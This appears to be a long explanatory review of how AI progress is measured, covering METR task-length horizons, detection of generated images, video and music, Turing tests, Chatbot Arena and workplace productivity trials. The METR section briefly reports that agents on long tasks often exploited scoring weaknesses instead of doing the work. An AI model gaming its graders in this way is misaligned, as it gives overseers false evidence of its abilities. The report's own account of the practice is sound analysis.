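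*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that success declines with task length because an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate would then halve each time the task got longer by the length of its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR found larger gaps. For Claude Opus 4.5, the horizons were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A constant risk of error is therefore too simple an explanation, probably because tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for a model.

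METR's task lengths also reflect how long the work takes someone new to the project. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with METR's own programmers on a few repairs to METR's code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a programmer who maintained the code 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the METR programmers' times, so a task that METR counts as an hour long may take only a few minutes for the person who would otherwise do it.

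### The latest horizons and the shortage of long tasks

These are METR's estimates for some leading models. It has revised its set of tasks over time, so small differences between models mean little.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
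| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early version, added May 2026 | About 16 hours or more |

Time horizons have grown faster since 2023. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, still gave a doubling time of about 197 days since 2019, but only 131 days for models released since 2023. The older tasks had given 165 days for those recent models, so the choice of tasks affects the estimate, although the margins of error overlap. By October 2026, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. At that rate, horizons grow about sevenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate.

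The most recent horizons are the least certain. METR can measure a model's limit only if the model fails enough tasks, and it had few tasks that the best models of 2026 could not do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Starting from o3, the old trend of doubling every seven months would have given a horizon of about five hours by the time Opus 4.6 was released, and doubling every 129 days would have given about nine. The interval can't rule out either trend. METR had already lowered its estimate for the model from about 14.5 hours to 12 after correcting a mistake in its calculations. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR, added that researchers had often guessed how long the longest tasks take humans. METR now warns that any measurement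 above 16 hours is unreliable.

Adding long tasks to a benchmark is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new tasks, at 32 hours a task, would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Agents also sometimes cheat. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the agent had exploited a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the work.

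In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Time horizons were still growing exponentially on tasks that a program can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

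The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care that went into the tasks but rejected ranking them by how long they take people. Some things are quick for people and hard for a model, such as simple spatial reasoning, and the reverse is also common. On METR's tasks, however, Kwa and colleagues found that human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success. This doesn't show that human time would be as useful a guide for other kinds of work.

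Equal steps on METR's scale also aren't equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes and o1 had one of 40, near the two ends of the flat stretch, so some of the apparent speed-up after 2023 may come from the scale, though this can't explain the growth since o1.

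Another objection, made by Witkin in *Against the METR graph*, is that METR timed very few people and drew them largely from its own circle. METR's replies stress its contractors' qualifications but admit that the human data have flaws. Counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed longest often gave up. The contractors' own time horizon, calculated in the same way as a model's, would be only about 90 minutes, even though many were paid to work for up to eight hours. METR thinks this figure is too low because the payment scheme encouraged people to abandon hard tasks.

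These flaws seem to affect the size of the horizons more than their growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's calculations with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but leaves the growth rate unchanged. The trend would be wrong if the errors grew with task length, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check that.

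### Tidy tasks and real work

The most common objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Kwa and colleagues listed the main differences: a program scores every task, no other people or agents are involved, single mistakes rarely have serious consequences, and little changes unless the agent changes it. To see whether these differences distorted the trend, they rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. The test was limited because even the messiest tasks were scored automatically. METR later found that agents succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

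METR also acknowledges that its results apply mainly to software. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a 12-hour horizon in programming could therefore have a much shorter or longer one in accounting.

Evidence from real work became available in November 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents completed its researchers' own tasks without help:

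| Estimated human work | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. That is far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, but the growth is almost as fast. The 80% horizon would have risen only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These estimates are crude because each month has only two data points, and the 80% figures are especially uncertain because they lie well outside the range of the data.

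The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concluded from data of this kind that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. He also argued that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. He is right that a model with a 16-hour horizon shouldn't be expected to take over two days of a colleague's work. But part of the gap may come from OpenAI and METR counting different people's hours. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know their projects well, METR's comparison of contractors and insiders suggests multiplying them by 5 to 18. Two hours of an insider's work would then be 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale, in line with its measurements. METR got that ratio from only a few small repairs, so it may not apply to research.

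The slower growth at 80% is harder to explain away, and it matters more to an employer. An agent that succeeds half the time can still save work if someone can check its results quickly, but otherwise it needs to be reliable.

Some of METR's newest tasks require judgement that a program can't score. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Newsroom America reports that METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish because people have to judge each result.

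## Human judgements of generated pictures, video, music and conversation

A program can check repaired software by running it, but a picture or a song has no correct answer, so researchers ask people whether they can tell a model's output from human work, or which of two outputs they prefer. When half the items in a detection test are generated, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

### Pictures

The first DALL-E made small, blurry pictures that few people would have taken for photographs. In 2022 DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion could make a convincing photograph of one person or object, but they often drew hands with too many fingers and signs with meaningless lettering. They also confused the properties of neighbouring objects, such as the colours in a request for a red cube on top of a blue one. DALL-E 2 probably misspelled words because the numerical encoding that guided it kept the meaning of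 a description but not its spelling.

Version 5 of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, drew noticeably better hands when it came out in March 2023. That month many people mistook a Midjourney picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket for a real photograph. OpenAI's DALL-E 3, released that autumn, followed long descriptions better and could usually spell a short phrase. By the end of 2024, the best systems made mistakes mostly in crowded scenes, small print and distant faces.

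Participants in *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) sorted a mixture of real and generated images with 61.3% accuracy. They recognised 67% of the real photographs but 56% of the generated images, and the best participant scored 73%. *Human vs. AI* (2024) cites a similar experiment in which average accuracy was 49%. People with more experience of generated images did not do significantly better in either experiment.

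Later results differ widely. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people judged sets of 20 images, taking about seven seconds per image, and were right 54% of the time. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people correctly identified 76% of generated images and 74% of real photographs.

The choice of pictures probably explains much of this gap. Pavão deliberately used difficult cases, mostly simple portraits. In the other experiment, accuracy on individual generated images ranged from 32% to 99%, and the 99% was for a full-body picture with obvious faults. An average over many outputs is a better measure of the generator, but Pavão's figure may be a better guide to the risk of deception, because someone who wants to fool people will post only the most convincing picture.

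People lost the ability to spot generated faces before they lost it for other kinds of pictures. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment, before DALL-E 2, in which participants often did no better than chance and frequently mistook synthetic faces for real ones. For art, the same review cites a study in which people identified generated works with moderate accuracy. But participants in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* could not reliably tell generated art from human art, and they liked the generated images more. That preference depends on which human works the researchers chose for comparison.

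*Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* reviews experiments in which people were close to chance at identifying AI-generated faces, videos, artworks, poems and other texts, even when they reported high confidence. The 2026 review still describes the evidence on images as mixed, though it includes a large study across several countries in which people often scored at or below chance on images, audio and text.

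All these experiments test whether a picture looks real or pleasing at a glance. An illustrator also needs the picture to match the brief, and may need a character to look the same in twenty pictures, neither of which a detection test measures.

### Video

In 2022, research systems from Meta and Google made silent video clips lasting a few seconds. A widely shared generated clip from early 2023 showed the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti, with his face changing shape from frame to frame. Commercial generators that year still made clips of a few seconds, in which objects often merged or vanished.

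By February 2024 Sora could keep people and scenery fairly consistent for up to a minute. OpenAI acknowledged that in Sora's videos someone might bite a biscuit and leave no mark, animals could appear from nowhere and glass did not shatter properly. The version OpenAI released in December was limited to 20-second videos. Google announced Veo 2 the same month, and said it produced extra fingers and unexpected objects less often than other models but still struggled to stay consistent in scenes with complex motion.

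A generated video can look realistic and still show something physically impossible. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a test based on films of real experiments with fluids, light, solid objects, magnets and heat. The model continues a film, and a program compares the continuation with what really happened. The results suggested that models can learn some physical principles from video alone, but that large gaps remained.

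*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) corrected flaws in Physics-IQ, refining 57.6% of its samples and improving more than a third of its prompts. The rankings of six models on the old and new versions had a correlation of only 0.46, where 1 means the same order, so about four of the 15 possible pairs of models changed order. Small differences in earlier Physics-IQ scores are therefore poor evidence that one model understands physics better than another.

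Video models have since gained sound. Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, both released in 2025, generate speech and sound effects to match the picture.

### Music

OpenAI's Jukebox (2020) could generate recordings with singing, but they tended to wander. In *Generating Rhythm Game Music with Jukebox* (2024), listeners gave human music an average of 3.83 out of 5 for musicality and Jukebox's music 2.85. They used 199 negative and 23 positive descriptions for excerpts they believed were generated, and 19 negative and 161 positive for excerpts they believed were human. These counts include wrong guesses, so some listeners may have criticised music because they thought a machine had made it, while others may have guessed that a machine had made it because they disliked it.

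By 2024 two commercial services, Suno and Udio, could turn a short description into a finished song with lyrics. For *SONICS* (2024), members of the public judged whether 25-second clips from a set of 520 were AI-generated. They correctly identified 82% of the clips from one version of Suno, which often had mechanical-sounding voices, but only 23% of those from one version of Udio. Detection software did better than people on every group of clips.

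*Echoes of Humanity* (2025) gave listeners one human song and one generated song and asked which was which. When the researchers paired the songs at random, listeners did no better than guessing. The human songs came from independent artists, so this doesn't show that a model could produce a song that listeners would mistake for the work of a particular famous artist, a milestone whose arrival AI researchers have been asked to predict in surveys.

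Short clips also hide weaknesses in structure. SONICS used 25-second clips partly because listeners find it hard to notice how distant parts of a song relate, so longer clips did not necessarily help. But a composer who wants a theme to return in a changed form after three minutes would notice if it didn't.

### Turing tests

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and then says which is which. In an early mass version, players chatted with a single partner for two minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) recounts that more than 1.5 million people played. They correctly judged whether their partner was a person or a bot in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of games against a bot.

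In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a controlled experiment with 500 participants. Each judge talked for five minutes with either a person or a program. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to play a young person who used slang, made spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously. They included ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, to check that judges wouldn't take just any program for a person.

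In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), 284 participants played 1,023 games closer to Turing's design, in which the judge talked with a person and a program side by side for five minutes in total. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that the researchers later repeated this with 205 new participants and 15 minutes per game. The table shows how often judges chose each partner as the human.

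| Partner | One partner, 5 minutes | Side by side, 5 minutes | Side by side, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real person | 67% | | |
| ELIZA | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4, with persona | 54% | | |
| GPT-4o, without persona | | 21% | |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with persona | | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | | 36% | |
| GPT-4.5, with persona | | 73% | |
| GPT-5, with persona | | | 59% |

The title of the 2024 paper is a little too strong. Judges performed at chance when identifying GPT-4, but they recognised real people significantly more often than they mistook GPT-4 for a person. If half the conversations had been with GPT-4 and half with people, judges would have been right about 56% of the time. The result for GPT-4.5 is more striking, because judges who could compare it directly with a person usually chose GPT-4.5 as the human.

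Passing depended heavily on the persona, and most judges didn't test knowledge or reasoning. In 2024, 43% of the reasons judges gave for their verdicts concerned writing style and only 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning. Judges who asked about logic or mathematics were right 78% of the time, though the questions may not have been the cause. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen now says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

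GPT-4-Turbo failed a Turing test that had no time limit. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) found that 36 of 37 judges correctly identified it as the machine, after an average of about 14 minutes. For comparison, they ran the game Turing used to introduce his idea, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and only 16 of 37 judges were right. They suggested that short time limits might explain why models had passed earlier tests.

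Time is probably not the main explanation. Judges in their own experiment were no more accurate in longer games, and GPT-5 passed with 15 minutes. Their prompt told the model to write formally, while Jones and Bergen's told it to use slang. Their judges and human contestants also came from the same university, so the judges could ask about shared experiences, which may have helped them. Jones and Bergen's student judges did slightly better than strangers recruited online.

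Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail in Finnish, which has much less training text than English. In May 2026 they ran 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes with ChatGPT 5.2, which wrote its own instructions for playing a human. Seventeen judges were right in their final verdicts, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right, partly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. The sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to detect the model, but the result weakens the objection that models pass as human only with an elaborate prompt written by researchers.

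### Chatbot Arena

In 2023 the research group LMSYS launched Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on chatbots' answers. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and chooses one, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

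The site converts votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a method from the 1950s. On the scale it publishes, the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 means 76%. A program finds the set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes most probable. If A beats B and B beats C, each 64% of the time, A's rating will be about 200 points above C's, even if voters have never compared A and C directly.

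A single rating doesn't show how one model's lead over another varies with what people ask. In a small test with another model as the judge, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 on 97% of requests to program a game but on only 53% of requests about films. The ratings therefore depend on what visitors choose to ask, and Chiang and colleagues expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers.

Visitors also miss mistakes. Graduate students who fact-checked 160 pairs of answers agreed with the visitors' votes 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to visitors who voted carelessly or overlooked factual errors. The students preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the weaker models by a wider margin than visitors did, so in this sample the visitors' errors made its lead look smaller but did not reverse the order.

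Presentation also affects votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed when the organisers corrected for answers' length and formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes how they later extended the correction to emojis and emotional tone.

Some companies could also raise their ratings by privately testing several versions of a model on the site, which let them publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each measured rating had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

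Access to the site's data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a test of similar questions from 23.5% to 49.9%. The researchers disclosed that several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

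The votes also show that people's standards rise. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models that had not changed. In the 14 pairs of models that visitors compared often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, while the stronger model in a pair won about as often in 2024 as before. Individual voters became harsher over time, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain the trend.

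Over the same period, the models on the site improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 rating points. Yet the share of votes in which visitors rejected both answers rose slightly, from 19.4% to 20.6%. Complaints that chatbots have stopped improving are therefore weak evidence that progress has stopped.

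## Trials and usage records from the workplace

A vote on Chatbot Arena shows which answer a visitor prefers, but not whether either answer would save anyone work. Researchers test that by giving a model to some workers and withholding it from others. If they assign workers to the groups at random, a large difference in speed or quality probably comes from the model.

### One program and one piece of writing

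The most widely repeated result comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), which tested the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. In mid-2022, researchers hired 95 freelance programmers, mostly from India and Pakistan, to write a simple web server that passed 12 tests, and paid them more for finishing faster. Only one of the two groups had Copilot. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 56%.

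The 95% interval for that reduction runs from 21% to 89%, and the averages leave out the quarter of participants who never finished. Peng and colleagues did not assess the quality of the code, and three of the four worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. The task was a short exercise with no existing code to understand, which is close to the best case for a language model. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), every later study of a broader group of programmers found a smaller effect.

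*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) tested ChatGPT on workplace writing with 444 marketers, managers, consultants and other professionals. Each did two writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release or a delicate email, and a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT between the tasks. On the second task, this half took 17 minutes on average, compared with 27 for the others. Professionals who didn't know which group had written each text gave the ChatGPT group an average grade of 4.5 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for the other group. The final version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023), has 453 participants and similar results.

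Weaker writers gained the most from ChatGPT. People who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second, but this correlation was weaker with ChatGPT (0.25) than without it (0.49).

One reason is that many participants contributed little to the text. Of those offered ChatGPT, 68% said they had submitted its first output unedited, and the group's grades were no higher than those for raw ChatGPT text. The experiment therefore mostly measured how well ChatGPT could do the tasks alone, when the instructions contained everything it needed and nobody would act on the result. Noy said in MIT Economics' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks* that he expects smaller gains in real jobs, because people have to check facts and write prompts.

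### Customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied people doing their normal jobs. A large software company gave its customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, a tool that read each chat and suggested replies. The tool used a version of GPT-3 trained further on the company's conversations, with extra weight on those of its best agents. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions.

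The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had few trainers and a limited budget. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare how agents' results changed after they got the tool with how results changed over the same months among agents who didn't have it yet. They used records of 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 received the tool.

This comparison matters because managers did not choose at random which agents received the tool. Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 problems an hour and those who never received it resolved 1.7, but the agents who received it were already faster beforehand, at 2.0 an hour. After adjusting for differences between agents and for their growing experience, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.3 problems an hour, or 15%. Customer satisfaction did not change noticeably.

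Less skilled agents resolved about 30% more problems an hour with the AI tool. New agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. The best agents gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly, probably because the tool's suggestions imitated what they already did. Some of the benefit lasted even when the tool was down, which suggests that agents had learned from it.

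These results come from one company, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or hiring. Effects can also go in opposite directions among people doing the same job. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in which response times fell by about 12% in one group of support agents and rose by about 9% in another.

### Consultants and a misleading spreadsheet

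In one of two 2023 experiments with GPT-4 at the Boston Consulting Group, 385 consultants completed 18 tasks to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. Graders gave the consultants without GPT-4 an average of 4.4 out of 10, and those with it between 5.7 and 5.9. Consultants without GPT-4 took 84 minutes to reach the last task, and those with it got there 19 to 23 minutes sooner. Both stronger and weaker consultants improved, but the weaker ones improved more.

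In the other experiment, consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to develop. They received a spreadsheet that seemed to contain the answer, along with interview notes that pointed to a different one. Without GPT-4, 84.5% of consultants chose correctly, compared with 60% and 71% in the two groups that had it.

The researchers had designed this case to make GPT-4 get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the materials, so the results don't measure how often consultants meet such problems. They show that skilled people can accept a plausible wrong answer that they would probably have avoided on their own. Both assignments looked like ordinary consulting work, so an employer would have difficulty telling them apart.

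### Experienced developers who became slower

By 2025 most trials had found gains, and experts expected a trial by METR to find them too. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

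Each programmer listed repairs and improvements that the project needed and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then decided at random, with even odds, whether the programmer could use AI. The results covered 246 tasks, which averaged two hours each. When the programmers could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

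| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. Programmers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions, and most reported making major changes to AI-written code. Waiting took only 4% of their time, so faster models alone would not have eliminated the slowdown. The programmers also knew their projects well, which left less for a model to add, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best.

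The sample was small, and the 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% slower. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time. The result is stronger evidence about how well people judge their own speed, because after weeks of using AI, the programmers still believed it had helped. Participants in the Copilot trial underestimated the benefit, guessing that Copilot had saved 35% of their time when the measured saving was 56%.

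Putting the trials on one scale shows a pattern. (For customer support, 15% more problems solved per hour means about 13% less time on each.)

| Trial | Work | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One short program, written from scratch | −56% |
| Noy and Zhang | Short professional texts | −37% |
| Boston Consulting Group | Invented product launch | −22% to −28% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Real customer chats | −13% |
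| Becker and colleagues | Real repairs to large, familiar projects | +19% |

The savings shrink as the work moves from set exercises to people's actual jobs. The trials also used different models and kinds of workers, so the table doesn't prove that more realistic work caused the decline. But better models can't explain the pattern, since the customer-support tool was the oldest of the five and the programmers who slowed down used the newest.

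### The follow-up and its missing tasks

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It included 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial, and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

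METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse.

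Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. With AI, eight of them take 10% less time and the other two take half an hour each, so the total falls from 20 hours to 15.4, a saving of 23%. If the programmer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the researchers would measure a saving of only 10%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, tried to correct for the missing tasks and people. Using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, it estimated a time saving of about 20%, compared with about 6% in METR's data as a whole. Time was also hard to measure because programmers often did something else while an agent worked.

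METR thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before. A participant in the first trial had the same impression. He wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he could believe AI had slowed him down at the time, but found this much harder to believe of later models. Such impressions are weak evidence, given how wrong the first group's were. METR now plans shorter, more intensive trials and experiments with fixed tasks, which would stop participants from choosing which tasks to leave out.

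### How many people used AI, and what happened to their pay

While these trials were running, the number of weekly ChatGPT users reported by OpenAI rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024. But the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans in late 2024 and estimated that generative AI assisted only 1% to 5% of all working hours. About 23% of workers had used it for their job in the previous week, and 9% used it every working day.

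The most detailed study of how chatbots affected pay comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed especially useful, including software developers, teachers, journalists and office clerks. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours, and compared how chatbot users and similar non-users had fared since ChatGPT's release.

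By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, the researchers found no average effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out one larger than 2%. The same was true of daily chatbot users and those who reported large time savings. Employment of young people had fallen in the exposed occupations, as in the United States, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and those who did often moved to better-paid work, but too few did so to raise average earnings.

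Employers' policies made a large difference to use:

| Workplace | Ever used a chatbot at work | Used one daily |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | 41% | 7% |
| All three | 93% | 28% |

In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), users estimated an average time saving of 3%, and 85% said they spent at least some of the time saved on other tasks. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% said AI had created extra work for them, mostly dealing with students' use of it.

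Productivity can rise while pay stays the same. A salaried worker who finishes a report early usually earns the same that month and records the same hours. Comparing AI users with non-users would also miss any effect that reached both groups equally, such as lower prices for everyone's work. The study is strong evidence against a large early effect on users' pay, but much weaker evidence about how much more they produced.

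### Why high scores went with small gains

Part of the gap between test scores and gains at work arises because people use AI for only a fraction of their work. Suppose someone spends a fifth of her week on the kind of writing that Noy and Zhang tested, uses ChatGPT for half of it and saves 37% of the time on that half. She saves 3.7% of her week, close to the average that Danish users reported. Even a model that did this writing instantly would save her only 10% of her week unless she used it more widely.

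Another part is the cost of checking. If a task takes T minutes by hand, prompting and checking take c minutes, and the model's answer is usable with probability p, the expected time with AI is

c + (1 − p) × T

If the worker redoes failed tasks by hand, using a model saves time on average only when p, its chance of success, is greater than c/T, where c is the time spent prompting and checking and T is the time the task takes by hand. For an hour-long task with 15 minutes of prompting and checking, a model that succeeds half the time cuts the average to 45 minutes. If prompting and checking take 35 minutes, the same model raises the average to 65 minutes. A benchmark measures only p, because a program checks the answers and takes none of the worker's time. The formula also assumes that the worker notices every bad answer, but many of the consultants with the misleading spreadsheet did not.

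Benchmarks also supply the context a task needs and set a lower standard for finished work. The programmers in METR's first trial complained that AI didn't know the unwritten rules of their projects. In early tests on some of the same projects, METR found that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation, tests or required formatting. Such code might pass a benchmark that only runs it, but a colleague would still have to finish it.

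Faster work by one person may not speed up an organisation. *Vibe Coding* notes that by 2024, programmers in DORA, a large annual industry survey, commonly reported being more productive, while their organisations were delivering software more slowly and less reliably. Code waits longer for review if programmers write more of it but reviewers have no more time.

These results may mean that models were less capable than their scores implied. Becker and colleagues took the slowdown they found as some evidence for this. Employers' slowness to adapt can't easily explain that slowdown, because the programmers had the tools, some training and complete freedom over when to use AI, and they showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. If weak models were the problem, better ones should help the same people without any reorganisation. Results from programmers who returned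 for the second trial suggest this, but missing tasks and wide intervals make them weak evidence.

The other possible explanation is that organisations had not yet adapted. Humlum and Vestergaard compare the Danish results to a "productivity J-curve", in which companies first spend time on training and changing how they work, so measured productivity stays flat or dips before it rises. About a quarter of the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described involved fitting AI into their workplace. Employees also reported larger time savings where employers encouraged chatbot use. But both findings rely on self-reports, and a J-curve is hard to test early on, because early results would also be flat if the technology never raised productivity.

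The customer-support study suggests that, at least for routine work, how a model is deployed can matter more than how capable it is. GPT-3 was far behind the models of 2024 on every major benchmark, yet support agents got 15% more work done after their company trained it on its best conversations and put its suggestions where they were already typing. Capability seems to matter more for experts working on code they knew well, since correcting even much stronger models took more effort than the models saved.

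## Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about when machines will be able to do various tasks, from folding laundry to solving famous problems in mathematics. It tells them to ignore when anyone will adopt the machines, since a model may be able to do a job years before any company uses it that way. It also asks two questions about when machines will be able to do everything.

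High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation.

### The respondents

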